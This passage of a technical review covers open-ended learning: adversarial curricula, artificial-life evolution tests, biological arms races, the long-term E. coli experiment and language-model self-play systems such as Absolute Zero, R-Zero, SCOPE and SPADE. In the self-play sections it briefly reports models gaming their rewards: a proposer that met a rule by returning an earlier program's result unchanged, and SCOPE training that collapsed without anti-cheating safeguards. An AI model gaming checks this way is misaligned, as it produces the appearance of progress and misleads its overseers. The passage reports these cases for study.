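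In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025), the adversary builds the opponents themselves. Four defenders hold one end of a board with 10 lanes and 30 rows, and an attacker at the other end creates enemy units that advance on them. For each unit, the attacker chooses the lane and attributes such as health, speed and damage. The attacker earns a point for winning, which is close to the pure reward for failure that led to impossible mazes. An energy budget prevents it from creating an unbeatable wave, because powerful units use disproportionately more energy.

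After 500 games, averaged over 100 training runs, the defenders survived for 83 steps, compared with 19 when both sides acted at random. The table shows how often each side used four tactics that Hill defined:

| Tactic | Both sides trained | Both sides random | One side trained against a random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends units down both flanks | 94.0% of games | 10.3% | 13.7% |
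| Attacker sends one unit behind another | 98.2% | 6.7% | 21.2% |
| Defenders spread out | 92.6% | 0.8% | 13.2% |
| Defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | 0.5% | 9.3% |

Against a random attacker, the defenders survived for 216 steps but hardly used teamwork, and Hill reports that their learning plateaued. This supports the claim that the tactics came from mutual adaptation. The attacker used its two tactics less against random defenders, partly because those games lasted only 14 steps. Even per step, however, it used them about four times as often against defenders that were learning. Hill's definitions of the tactics are loose, and the one for sending units in tandem does not check that the front unit shields the one behind.

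Hill also describes survival times that rise and dip as each side learns to counter the other. The published curve is an illustration, not data from a run, so it can't show whether the arms race continued. The 500 games were also too few to tell, since hide-and-seek agents needed 25 million to build their first forts.

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in simulated traffic, where one policy learned to drive all the controlled cars in scenarios recorded from real roads. The method replays high-scoring scenarios instead of sampling all scenarios evenly. One score estimates regret. Another is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of cars that reach their goals, so a scenario scores highest when half of them succeed. With 1,000 training scenarios, replay reached a 99 per cent success rate on new scenarios a billion steps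 earlier than even sampling and cut training time by 77 per cent. With 80,000 scenarios it needed 72 per cent fewer steps, although favouring crowded scenarios worked just as well at that scale.

The p × (1 − p) score avoids having to estimate regret, but it would not solve the problem with the T-maze. An agent that guesses there succeeds half the time, so the maze would always have the highest possible score.

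Koprulu and colleagues argue that self-play keeps scenarios useful for longer. As some cars improve, they take different paths and get in the way of others, which can make an easy scenario difficult again. If one car learns to merge promptly, for example, the car behind it may have to learn to brake. The rankings changed a good deal during training, and with some scores, between 48 and 70 different scenarios appeared in the top ten.

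That is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it. Noisy scores would also reshuffle a ranking, and the team did not compare self-play with training a single car among recorded traffic. Their results also suggest that the effect fades. The fastest methods ended with the lowest p × (1 − p) scores, so few scenarios still had uncertain outcomes.

### What the adversary has to build with

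Letting an adversary choose the environment adds one move to the start of the game. If the adversary has finitely many environments to choose from, the argument for a skill ceiling in Go applies here too. Dennis and colleagues prove their main result by treating the adversary and the second agent as one player in a zero-sum game against the learner. At a Nash equilibrium of that game, the learner's worst-case regret is as low as it can be, and the curriculum stops. Because of regret stagnation, it can stop while the learner still has much of the environment to learn.

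Learned world models like Genie 3 don't build environments from a fixed list of parts, but their training data can limit them. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, trained a world model on recorded play from simple video games and then trained agents entirely inside it, replaying the imagined episodes that seemed most instructive. They report strong results on game levels the agents had never seen. But every imagined episode begins from a recorded situation, and the model learned what can happen next from the same recordings, so their contents limit the episodes it can generate.

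| System | What it can vary | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED's mazes | Start, goal and blocks | The moves, and the task of reaching a goal |
| POET | Stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness, up to a maximum | The walker's body and its reward |
| Enhanced POET | The whole outline of the ground | The walker's body and its reward |
| Hill's attacker | The lane and attributes of each unit | How units behave and what defenders can do |
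| Driving scenarios | Which recorded scenario comes next | The recorded roads and the reward |
| *Imagined Autocurricula* | The starting situation and length of an episode | The games in the recordings |

If Hill's attacker can use every whole number in its ranges, it can choose from about 5.8 billion different units. All of them advance along a lane and stop to attack any defender within range. As in XLand, the number of combinations is a poor measure of how many skills they require, unless the generator can also write new rules, as language models that write environments can.

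Opponents are again the exception, since MAESTRO's co-players are policies rather than items on a list, but skill in its arena games still has a limit.

POET and its successor provide the most direct evidence that the building blocks matter, since the successor's richer terrain generator kept producing new courses for at least three times as long. Wang and colleagues still expect the number of new courses to level off eventually. The networks that generate the terrain can grow without limit, so the ceiling argument for finite games does not strictly apply. But the walker has two legs and four motors, and at some point earlier walkers will already be able to cross every new course that is physically possible for it.

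## Open-endedness and the record of artificial evolution

Enhanced POET kept adding obstacle courses, but not necessarily new skills, so whether a system keeps producing novelty depends on what counts as new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as *open-ended* if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by it.

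### Surprising but learnable

In the definition, a system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as the successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer studies the first t artifacts and then tries to predict a later one, number T. The average error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

- *Novelty*: for every t and every later T, there is a still later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
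- *Learnability*: for every T, and any t and t′ with t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose the prediction error always equals the distance between the last artifact seen and the one to predict. After 10 artifacts, the error is 10 for the 20th and 20 for the 30th, so later artifacts are always harder to predict. After 20 artifacts, the error for the 30th has fallen to 10, so seeing more artifacts always reduces the error.

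The observer also chooses what to predict, and must do so without knowing the system. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a research student who reads another laboratory's papers for their methods and ignores the font.

A television that shows random static fails the test for open-endedness because the observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that no pattern is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails. Each new channel can be a surprise, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict it.

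A learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors also fails the definition, because an observer who has seen one full round can predict every later version. Long cycles are harder to judge, because nobody could watch one of Go's longest cycles until it repeats. The definition measures surprise, which is the same as skill only if the observer chooses to predict skill. During such a cycle, an observer who predicts opening moves might be surprised for a lifetime, while one who predicts results against a fixed set of opponents would see no lasting improvement.

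Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended to a professional Go player, because its successive versions play winning moves that professionals would rarely choose, and people do better against it after studying its games. It would not be open-ended to an oracle that knows Go's equilibrium strategy and predicts how often each version wins against that strategy, because no version would surprise the oracle. An average player is surprised earlier in AlphaGo's training than a professional, but at some point can no longer learn from its moves.

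This is compatible with the ceiling on skill in a fixed game. Go has finitely many deterministic strategies, so one of them must be the hardest for a given observer to predict, and novelty must end by the time the system reaches it. Hughes and colleagues allow for such cases by calling a system *finitely* open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time limit. They also point out that an open-ended system need not explore a whole problem, and cite the simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs.

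An observer's limited memory can also end open-endedness. Someone who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles will at first find each one surprising and the earlier ones helpful for understanding it. Once their memory is full, they start to forget, and if they forget what a derivative is, they will find the article on the chain rule harder. The sequence is then no longer learnable for this reader.

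### Where novelty runs out

Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to four kinds of system, with a human as the main observer:

| System | Artifacts | Verdict | What ends the novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Versions of the program during training | Open-ended, but only within Go | The observer's ability to learn from it |
| AdA, the agent trained in XLand 2.0 | Versions of the agent during training | Open-ended for about a month of training | The variety of tasks and the size of the network |
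| POET | Walkers and their obstacle courses | Open-ended for a time | Walkers that can cross every possible terrain |
| Foundation models, such as language models, trained on fixed data | What the model produces | Not open-ended for an observer who can model the training data | Nothing new is left once the observer has learned the data |

They add that with ten times as much computing power, AdA would "almost certainly" stop being open-ended. The AdA paper reported that progress slowed but did not stop, so the one-month limit is an estimate. They suggest how to run an experiment that measures people's prediction errors, but none of their four verdicts comes from one.

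Hughes and colleagues' conclusion about foundation models depends on the training dataset being fixed. They acknowledge that developers periodically retrain their models on new data, and they suggest that models that generate and test their own ideas may offer a route to open-endedness.

### Simulated creatures and self-copying programs

Long before anyone trained agents in XLand, researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms, were asking whether evolution in a computer could go on indefinitely. Karl Sims's *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994) is an early example of artificial evolution with explicit contests. Sims evolved both his creatures' bodies, made of jointed blocks, and the neural circuits that moved them. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube, and each scored more the closer it ended up to the cube relative to its opponent. Some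 creatures fell on the cube and covered it, some pushed it out of reach, and others used an arm to hold the opponent off.

Sims's runs produced impressive variety, but they lasted only about a hundred generations, too few to tell whether new strategies would keep appearing. Miconi and Channon ran a similar contest for longer, and it converged on one type of creature.

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray introduced in the early 1990s, has no built-in contest or score. Ray put a self-copying program of 80 instructions into a block of computer memory. Copying errors produced variants, which competed for memory and processor time. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' code instead. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Nobody had programmed a parasite, so this is a good example of emergent complexity. But shorter programs copy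 themselves faster, so the same competition favoured programs that did less.

Avida, a later platform for self-copying programs, lets researchers reward particular abilities. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski and three colleagues gave programs extra processor time for performing logical operations, with the largest reward for the most complex one, EQU. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 when the researchers rewarded only EQU. The simpler operations were stepping stones, much like the easier courses in POET. Because the researchers wrote the list of rewards, the experiment shows how evolution can reach a difficult goal on a list, but not whether it would add goals of its own.

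### Counting what evolution keeps

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed comparing such systems with *evolutionary activity statistics* instead of judging them by eye. These statistics track *components*, which may be genes, whole programs or families of animals. Channon's *Passing the ALife test* describes the calculation. A component's activity count rises by one at every time step in which it exists, and a component that dies out no longer contributes to the total.

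Suppose a simulation contains one gene that has existed for 10 steps and another that has existed for 3, while a third died out after 50. The diversity is 2, the total activity is 13 and the mean activity is 6.5. *New activity* includes only components whose count falls within a chosen window, high enough to exclude most that have survived by luck but low enough to exclude those that succeeded long ago. If the window runs from 2 to 4, only the second gene qualifies, and new activity per component is 3/2, or 1.5.

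A gene may also last a long time by luck. Researchers therefore run a *shadow* of the simulation, with the same births, deaths and mutation rates but with random selection of the organisms that reproduce or die. Activity counts only if it exceeds what the shadow produces. The results place a system in one of three classes:

- Class 1 has no new activity.
- Class 2 has new activity, but diversity and mean activity stay within limits.
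- Class 3 has new activity, and diversity, mean activity or both grow without limit.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the test needs new activity as well as a growing total. Each strategy keeps coming back, so its count grows without limit. But after the first few rounds no strategy is new enough to fall inside the window, so the cycle belongs in class 1.

Bedau and his colleagues applied the statistics to the fossil record, with families of organisms as components, and to two simulated worlds, Evita and Bugs. Total activity and diversity rose strongly in the fossil record but not in the simulations. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that two other simulations, Tierra and Echo, also did not reach the top class.

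The comparison between the fossil record and artificial systems is inexact. Nobody can rerun the history of life with random selection, so the fossil record has no shadow run to serve as a control. A family that lasts for millions of years is also a very different component from a gene in a short simulation. Even so, the difference in trend was large enough for Bedau, Snyder and Packard to suspect, in 1998, that no existing artificial system had reached class 3.

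### Whether Geb passed

Alastair Channon claimed to have built an open-ended evolutionary system, a world called Geb. It holds at most 400 organisms, each with a neural network that grows from its genes. The network can make the organism turn, reproduce or kill. Organisms are not scored, and selection comes from the other organisms. Channon counted a group of genes as a component only if an organism used it to build its network.

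A typical run lasted six million time steps and included over 580 million reproductions. In its last million steps, fewer than 3.5 per cent of activity counts in the shadow exceeded 280,000, while about 27 per cent of those in the real run exceeded 320,000. New activity stayed positive and mean activity kept rising, so Geb met the criteria for class 3. Diversity could not grow without limit, because Channon had capped the number of organisms and neurons. Three of the 20 runs were exceptions, two because the population nearly died out and one because a harmful mutation spread through the only surviving species.

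Channon then criticised the test himself. His first objection was that the shadow diverges from the run it is meant to mirror. After long selection, mutating a gene in the real population is more likely to produce another successful gene than mutating one in the shadow, so the two are no longer comparable.

His second objection was to the use of the mean. Suppose a world always contains 50 genes, of which one survives forever and the others are each replaced after ten steps. The mean grows without limit because of the single survivor, while the median stays low. When Channon measured the median in Geb, it rose in both the real run and the shadow, and the difference between them seemed to level off. He trusted neither this negative result nor the positive one, and concluded that the test could not settle the question.

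In *Improving and still passing the ALife test*, Channon changed how the test corrects for chance and reported that Geb still passed. *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019) describes Geb as the only system classified as open-ended under the improved test. The improved test answers the objection about the shadow better than it answers a more basic one, which is that the statistics record which genes persist, and a gene can persist because it makes an old behaviour slightly more reliable.

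*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls the test the best available, but notes that few researchers use it and that it cannot show whether new activity builds on earlier activity. Other measures also have problems. Channon recalls that Chrystopher Nehaniv defined open-ended evolution as unbounded growth in a measure of complexity, then showed that a trivial system met the definition. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), the field still has no full consensus on a definition.

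The record since then is sparse. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) states that most artificial evolutionary systems plateau in complexity. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied activity statistics to a newer simulation, ToLSim, which only partly passed.

### Arms races in nature

Living things are the main evidence that evolution can keep going, and arms races are a popular explanation. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), describe how an adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, changes the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, which may then evolve a counter-adaptation. If both keep responding, the result may be a runaway escalation. Evolution gets a consistent direction because each lineage's environment includes other evolving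 lineages, as a passage quoted by Wadhawan (2013) in *101 evolutionary arms races and life* explains. The weather could not provide that direction, because a run of cold centuries is as likely to reverse as to continue. The arms-race explanation is the biological version of the argument for autocurricula.

The two sides rarely face equal pressure. A fox that loses a race misses a meal, but a rabbit that loses one dies, so selection for speed is stronger in rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs call this the *life-dinner principle*. An opposing effect, the *rare-enemy principle*, is that prey gain little from a defence against a predator they seldom meet. Many small birds never find a cuckoo's egg in their nest, but every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled a host. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko describe the relation between the two effects as a tug of war in *Asymmetric arms races between predators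 and prey*.

Dawkins and Krebs also consider how arms races end. One lineage may drive the other to extinction, or reach its optimum and keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a local optimum, as flowers and bees may have done, or the race may cycle. None of these outcomes involves unlimited improvement. They doubt that races between similar species matter much, because competitors tend to diverge instead of escalating, much as Neural MMO's populations spread out over the map.

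The arms race is therefore a reason to expect directed change for a while. Life as a whole can keep producing novelty even if every individual race stops, because new lineages and conflicts appear, which does not happen in a simulation with two fixed teams.

### Bacteria in a constant environment

An experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* tests the opposite case, in which the surroundings hardly change. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations from nearly identical ancestors. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to fresh medium, where the cells multiply for six to seven generations until they have used up the glucose. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can compete later bacteria against earlier ones, as game researchers do with archived agents. According to *Return of the coli* (2025), on the experiment's website, the populations had reached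 82,000 generations when the work resumed at Michigan State University in September 2025.

*Fitness* here is the ratio of two growth rates when an evolved population and a reference strain share a flask. One might expect it to reach a maximum once the bacteria have adapted to the medium. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two curves that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations, where t is the number of generations and the ancestor's fitness is 1:

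- With a ceiling: fitness = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4,431)
- Without a ceiling: fitness = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095

The first curve cannot exceed 1.70. The second, a *power law*, rises more and more slowly but has no maximum. To tell them apart, the team ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000 the bacteria gained 5.1 per cent, compared with the 1.3 per cent predicted by the first curve and the 3.9 per cent predicted by the power law.

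This result is fairly robust. The fitness of one strain relative to another predicted its fitness relative to a third, so the gains do not seem to come from a cycle. Such cycles can occur. In a yeast experiment described in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017), each new strain beat the one before it, but fitness relative to earlier strains declined. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated the bacteria's fitness per day instead of per generation and found the same long-term trend, although the ranking of the 12 populations changed.

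"No upper limit" describes the fitted curve, which grows extremely slowly. By the formula, fitness is 1.72 at generation 60,000 and would not double until about generation 89 million, some 37,000 years at the experiment's pace. A curve with a very distant ceiling would fit the data from 60,000 generations just as well. Jones's Hex agents also improved steadily until they reached perfect play. Lenski and colleagues write that adaptation can continue indefinitely, "or at least for a long time".

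The environment is also slightly less constant than the recipe suggests, because every cell competes with its relatives. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that the benefit of several early mutations depends on how common they are. In one population, two lineages have coexisted for over 40,000 generations because one is better at using glucose and the other at using acetate, a waste product. Lenski and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect such interactions to produce steady gains against a distant ancestor, so most of the measured improvement should reflect better adaptation to the shared conditions.

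### Better at glucose, or able to eat something else

Growing faster on the same sugar refines an existing ability. The medium also contains citrate, at about 12 times the glucose concentration, but *E. coli* normally can't take up citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved a way to use it. By generation 33,000, some cells in that population could consume all the citrate in the flask, and they took over.

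Lenski and colleagues left the population that eats citrate out of the fitness curve because the standard competitions no longer work for it. They also left out two populations that do not form countable colonies, so the evidence for improvement without a ceiling comes from nine populations that were still refining their use of glucose.

Each population has undergone billions of mutations, so a shortage of them cannot explain why the new ability took so long to evolve. To find the reason, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, added the first citrate mutation to bacteria from earlier in the population's history. This mutation switches on a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but alone it allows only weak growth. It gave an advantage of about 2 per cent when it arose. It would probably have given the original ancestor an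 advantage of about 1 per cent, although the evidence for this small effect is weak.

The team then tested 23 strains from the generations in between. The mutation clearly helped four of them and harmed 11, five of them by more than 20 per cent. Some mutations that improved growth on glucose had thus made the first step towards using citrate a disadvantage, and later ones restored its benefit.

Leon and colleagues conclude that competition blocked the ability to grow on citrate in two ways. Early on, cells with better glucose mutations would have driven out those with a small advantage from citrate. Competition then favoured mutations that kept the ability from evolving for thousands of generations. The ability could spread only after adaptation to glucose had slowed, which gave the first weak citrate eaters time to acquire further mutations. In hide-and-seek, the seekers found box surfing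 because the hiders had made the easier strategy useless, whereas competition among the bacteria kept rewarding the easier strategy of adapting to glucose. After 66,000 generations, none of the other 11 populations could grow on citrate.

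## Language models that set their own tasks

Agents in hide-and-seek and XLand began with random networks and learned everything from their simulators. A language model begins self-play after *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of human text and code. By then it can write programs and state mathematical problems, so it can set tasks as well as solve them.

According to *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), early self-play with language models mostly relied on material that people had prepared, such as example problems or a word game with a fixed vocabulary. From 2025, several groups removed most of that material. In their systems, a *proposer* sets a task, a *solver* attempts it and a *verifier* judges the attempt. Training adjusts the proposer and the solver so that each earns more reward. One model can play both roles, or two copies can take one each and train together.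 This approach is another answer to the "problem problem" of Leibo and colleagues. It could also be a cheap one, since major laboratories are considering spending over $1 billion a year on training environments.

### One round of Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a single model to propose and solve tasks, with the programming language Python as the verifier. Every task involves a short program, an input and the output that the program returns. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

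- In *deduction*, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it gets the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it.
- In *induction*, it gets some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program.

Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. In the abduction version, the solver can answer either [1, 2, 3] or [6], because Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs. In the induction version, the solver's program must also give the right output for inputs the solver has not seen.

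A round starts by showing the proposer a few of its earlier tasks and asking for a different one. Python runs the new program, rejects it if it fails or uses a forbidden package, and runs it again to check that the output stays the same. The solver then makes several attempts. If s is the share that succeed, the proposer earns:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

Tasks that the solver almost never solves usually get no reward, even though the formula seems to favour them. The system estimates s from a limited number of attempts, and on an extremely hard task all of them usually fail. Suppose there are eight attempts, each with a true chance p of success. All eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the reward is then 0 instead of 1, so the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

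| Solver's true chance of success | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

With eight attempts, the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four.

People supplied only one program, which returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. A coding model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) raised its average score on standard benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on programs.

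Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those it practised, the smallest model appeared to plateau after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving. All three used the same loop and verifier, so the limit came from the model being trained.

The team also started a run from a collection of programming problems from the website LeetCode. That run did better on coding at first, then levelled off at roughly the same score as the run that began with the trivial program.

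### Three ways to stall

Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks get harder automatically by requiring about half of the new programs to use one to three earlier ones. The proposer often satisfied the rule by calling an earlier program and returning its result unchanged, so the solver faced the same problem again. The team dropped the rule because it did no better than the simpler method.

A position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presents such trivial problems as a general tendency of Absolute Zero's proposer. But the *Absolute Zero* paper attributes them to the discarded rule, so they are weaker evidence against the final system.

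R-Zero, another system from 2025, trains a separate proposer and solver that start as copies of the same model. No program checks the answers. Instead, the solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer gets the highest reward for questions near the limit of the solver's ability. Liu, Qi and colleagues report that R-Zero's developers saw overall performance peak early and then decline.

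The voting rule is a plausible cause. Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, and its answer is 12 five times, 15 three times and some other number twice. If the right answer is 15, the vote selects 12 and training reinforces the mistake. This should rarely happen on easy questions, but the proposer is rewarded for questions on which the solver's answers disagree.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) presents a modified version called R-Few, whose proposer sees a few human examples. The paper also describes a filter that picks questions of medium difficulty from both human and generated pools. Using human examples makes the method less independent of human data but provides an outside check.

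*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that self-improvement has been strongest where the verifier is strongest. It ranks verifiers from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom. Absolute Zero's Python check ranks far above R-Zero's vote on that scale.

Tasks such as writing a research summary have no single answer to check. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to these tasks by using three copies of one model. The proposer reads a document and writes a task based on it. The verifier, which stays frozen during training, reads the same document and writes three to five criteria for a good answer. The solver never sees the document but can search up to five times before answering, and the verifier then marks whether the answer meets each criterion. The proposer's reward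 is highest when the solver meets half the criteria on average, and the solver does not train on tasks with an average score below 0.2 or above 0.8.

To test whether the proposer has to keep learning, the team froze it and continued to train the solver. The solver gained 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 when both trained, and its progress stalled after the first iteration. Its average score on the tasks rose to 0.71, which means the tasks had become too easy for it. That score was still inside the accepted band, so filtering by difficulty was not enough to keep the solver learning.

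When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding the proposer in Absolute Zero and trained only the solver, the average score fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. This seems to contradict the SCOPE result, but Absolute Zero's two roles share one network, so the proposer changes whenever the solver learns. SCOPE's frozen proposer was a separate model that did not change. Both results fit the view that the task-setter must keep up with the solver, whether or not it is rewarded itself.

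With both models training, SCOPE raised the score of one 8-billion-parameter model from 37.7 to 44.8 over six iterations, with each iteration adding less than the one before. The score was still rising when the run ended, but six points are too few to tell whether it was about to flatten or would have kept rising more and more slowly. Lenski and colleagues faced the same difficulty with 50,000 generations of bacteria.

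SCOPE also needed safeguards against cheating. Training collapsed by the third iteration when the team removed either the penalty for long answers or the checks that keep tasks tied to their documents. The frozen verifier may also limit how far the solver can improve, since the solver earns no credit for qualities that the verifier's criteria leave out. Using a smaller model to write the criteria lowered performance by 2.8 points, while using a larger model to grade the answers hardly helped.

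### Information that a limited learner can use

Liu, Qi and colleagues offer a general explanation for such stalls, which is that a loop can keep producing data without giving the model anything more to learn. They measure what the model can learn with a quantity that Finzi and colleagues (2026) named *epiplexity*.

The definition starts from data compression. Take all the models that fit within a parameter budget C and a computation budget T, and find the model P that minimises this total for the data X:

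length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to record data to which the model gives probability P(X), so it is small for data that the model predicts well. At the minimum, the length of P is the *learnable information*, the patterns worth storing in the model, and the logarithm measures what still looks random to a model of that size. This split depends on the learner as well as the data. For example, encrypted text is noise to a model that cannot break the code, despite its hidden structure.

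In practice, the team estimates learnable information by training a model on the data and measuring how much better it predicts each item afterwards. Three invented sets of tasks show the idea:

| Data | Bits needed at first sight | Bits needed after training | Learnable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums the model has already mastered | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Random digits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar kind of puzzle | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

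This measure separates random digits from a hard puzzle, whereas a difficulty score could treat them alike because the model does badly on both at first.

The team first compared task-setters and learners of different strengths on Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task. Stronger task-setters wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained much more of it than the other two kinds. As learner size increased, the measured information rose and then fell. The team attributes the fall to large models memorising small datasets instead of extracting patterns.

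The main experiment ran Absolute Zero's training on a model with 3 billion parameters for nine iterations and measured the tasks after each one. Liu, Qi and colleagues report that learnable information fluctuated dramatically instead of growing. Their figures show a more curious pattern, in which the values for each kind of task fall into two narrow groups:

| Kind of task | Lower group, in thousands of bits | Higher group, in thousands of bits | Solver's reward, first to last iteration | Proposer's reward, first to last iteration |
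|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 76–77 (5 iterations) | 459–474 (4 iterations) | −0.30 to −0.15 | −0.78 to −0.33 |
| Abduction | 49–50 (5 iterations) | 163–183 (4 iterations) | 0.15 to 0.94 | −0.15 to −0.46 |
| Deduction | 45 (2 iterations) | 146–160 (7 iterations) | −0.04 to 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

The induction figure jumped from 77 to 459 between the second and third iterations, fell back to 77 at the fifth and reached 474 at the ninth. It seems unlikely that the tasks changed so much and then changed back, so the fluctuations may come largely from the method of measurement. The figure is estimated by training a model on the tasks in repeated passes and taking the reading at the pass that gives the best compression. If the best pass shifts by one, the reading could jump while the tasks stay much the same.

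The experiment still gives some support to the claim of a stall. The values in each group rose by no more than 13 per cent over the whole run, so there is no sign of sustained growth. The imbalance is clearest in abduction, where the solver's reward came close to its maximum of 1 while the proposer's fell, as one would expect if the tasks had become too easy for the solver. Liu, Qi and colleagues write that rewards rose gradually for all three kinds of task, but this is not true of the abduction proposer.

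They propose three remedies:

- *Asymmetric co-evolution* exploits the fact that setting and checking a task is often easier than solving it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, and recovering them from the product is hard, so a weak model can train a stronger solver. The stronger solver's abilities must then pass back to the proposer and verifier, or the tasks fall behind.
- *Capacity growth* enlarges the network, or the amount of computation it may spend on each task, as training continues. A model of fixed size eventually has no room for more complicated patterns.
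- *Proactive information seeking* brings in outside material. The proposer searches for documents related to the solver's recent failures and builds tasks that require them, since a closed loop can only rearrange what pretraining supplied.

The team tested none of these remedies. Its self-play run also used a small model, similar in size to the one that had plateaued in the Absolute Zero experiments, so it gives little evidence about larger ones. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not widely validated, and that not all learnable information is useful. A model could learn a lot about the quirks of puzzles it invented without getting better at anything else. SCOPE offers some support for the first remedy, since progress stopped when the proposer no longer kept pace.

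### Environments written as programs

Liu, Yu and colleagues claim that SPADE, published in August 2026, avoids the stall. The same model acts both as a designer, which writes complete environments as Python programs, and as an agent, which learns to act in them. An environment might be a word-guessing game with six tries and feedback on every letter, or a simulated database that the agent must update using tools. The designer can write an environment's rules, whereas Dennis and colleagues' adversary could only place the blocks in a maze.

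The designer also writes a hint for each environment, and the agent plays with and without it. The difference in average reward serves as an estimate of regret, so the system needs no second agent. In one game about probing an optical fibre, the agent always failed without the hint and always succeeded with it, so the estimated regret was 1. In a game about audio, the hint raised the average reward from 0.30 to 0.65, so the estimated regret was 0.35. Estimated regret makes up 40 per cent of the designer's reward. The rest is highest when the agent wins between 40 and 60 per cent of its attempts without the hint.

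SPADE has two other safeguards against repetition. The designer bases its games on 15,000 mathematics and science documents and keeps a memory of earlier games on which hints made a large difference. The main run lasted 400 training steps, with up to 24 new games every four steps, so the agent trained on about 100 sets of games.

The table compares versions of a model with about 30 billion parameters by their average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning puzzles. Each score is the best that the version reached at any point in training.

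| Version | Best average score | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 | None |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 | Peaked near step 175, then faded |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 | Peaked near step 111, then faded |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 | Peaked near step 111, then faded |
| SPADE without the memory or designer training | 40.5 | Fell below the untrained model |
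| Full SPADE | 58.3 | Strongest late in the run |

Full SPADE gained 8.1 points over the untrained model and 5.3 over the best fixed collection of environments, which people had built. The version without documents stalled, and between steps 290 and 312 its designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

Liu, Yu and colleagues report that the full system, unlike the others, still showed gains late in the 400 steps, but they do not claim that its scores were still rising at the end. The share of games with a win rate between 20 and 80 per cent rose during training to about a third, so even the best version used most of its budget on games that were too easy, too hard or unusable. The designer did learn to make subtler games, as the share of its physics games that printed the governing formula in the opening text fell from 25 to 5 per cent.

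Scores on generated reasoning puzzles, the benchmarks most similar to the training games, rose by between 6 and 18 points, while scores on the two competition mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.3 and 0.9 points. SPADE therefore provides good evidence of new skill at puzzles and weaker evidence of general improvement.

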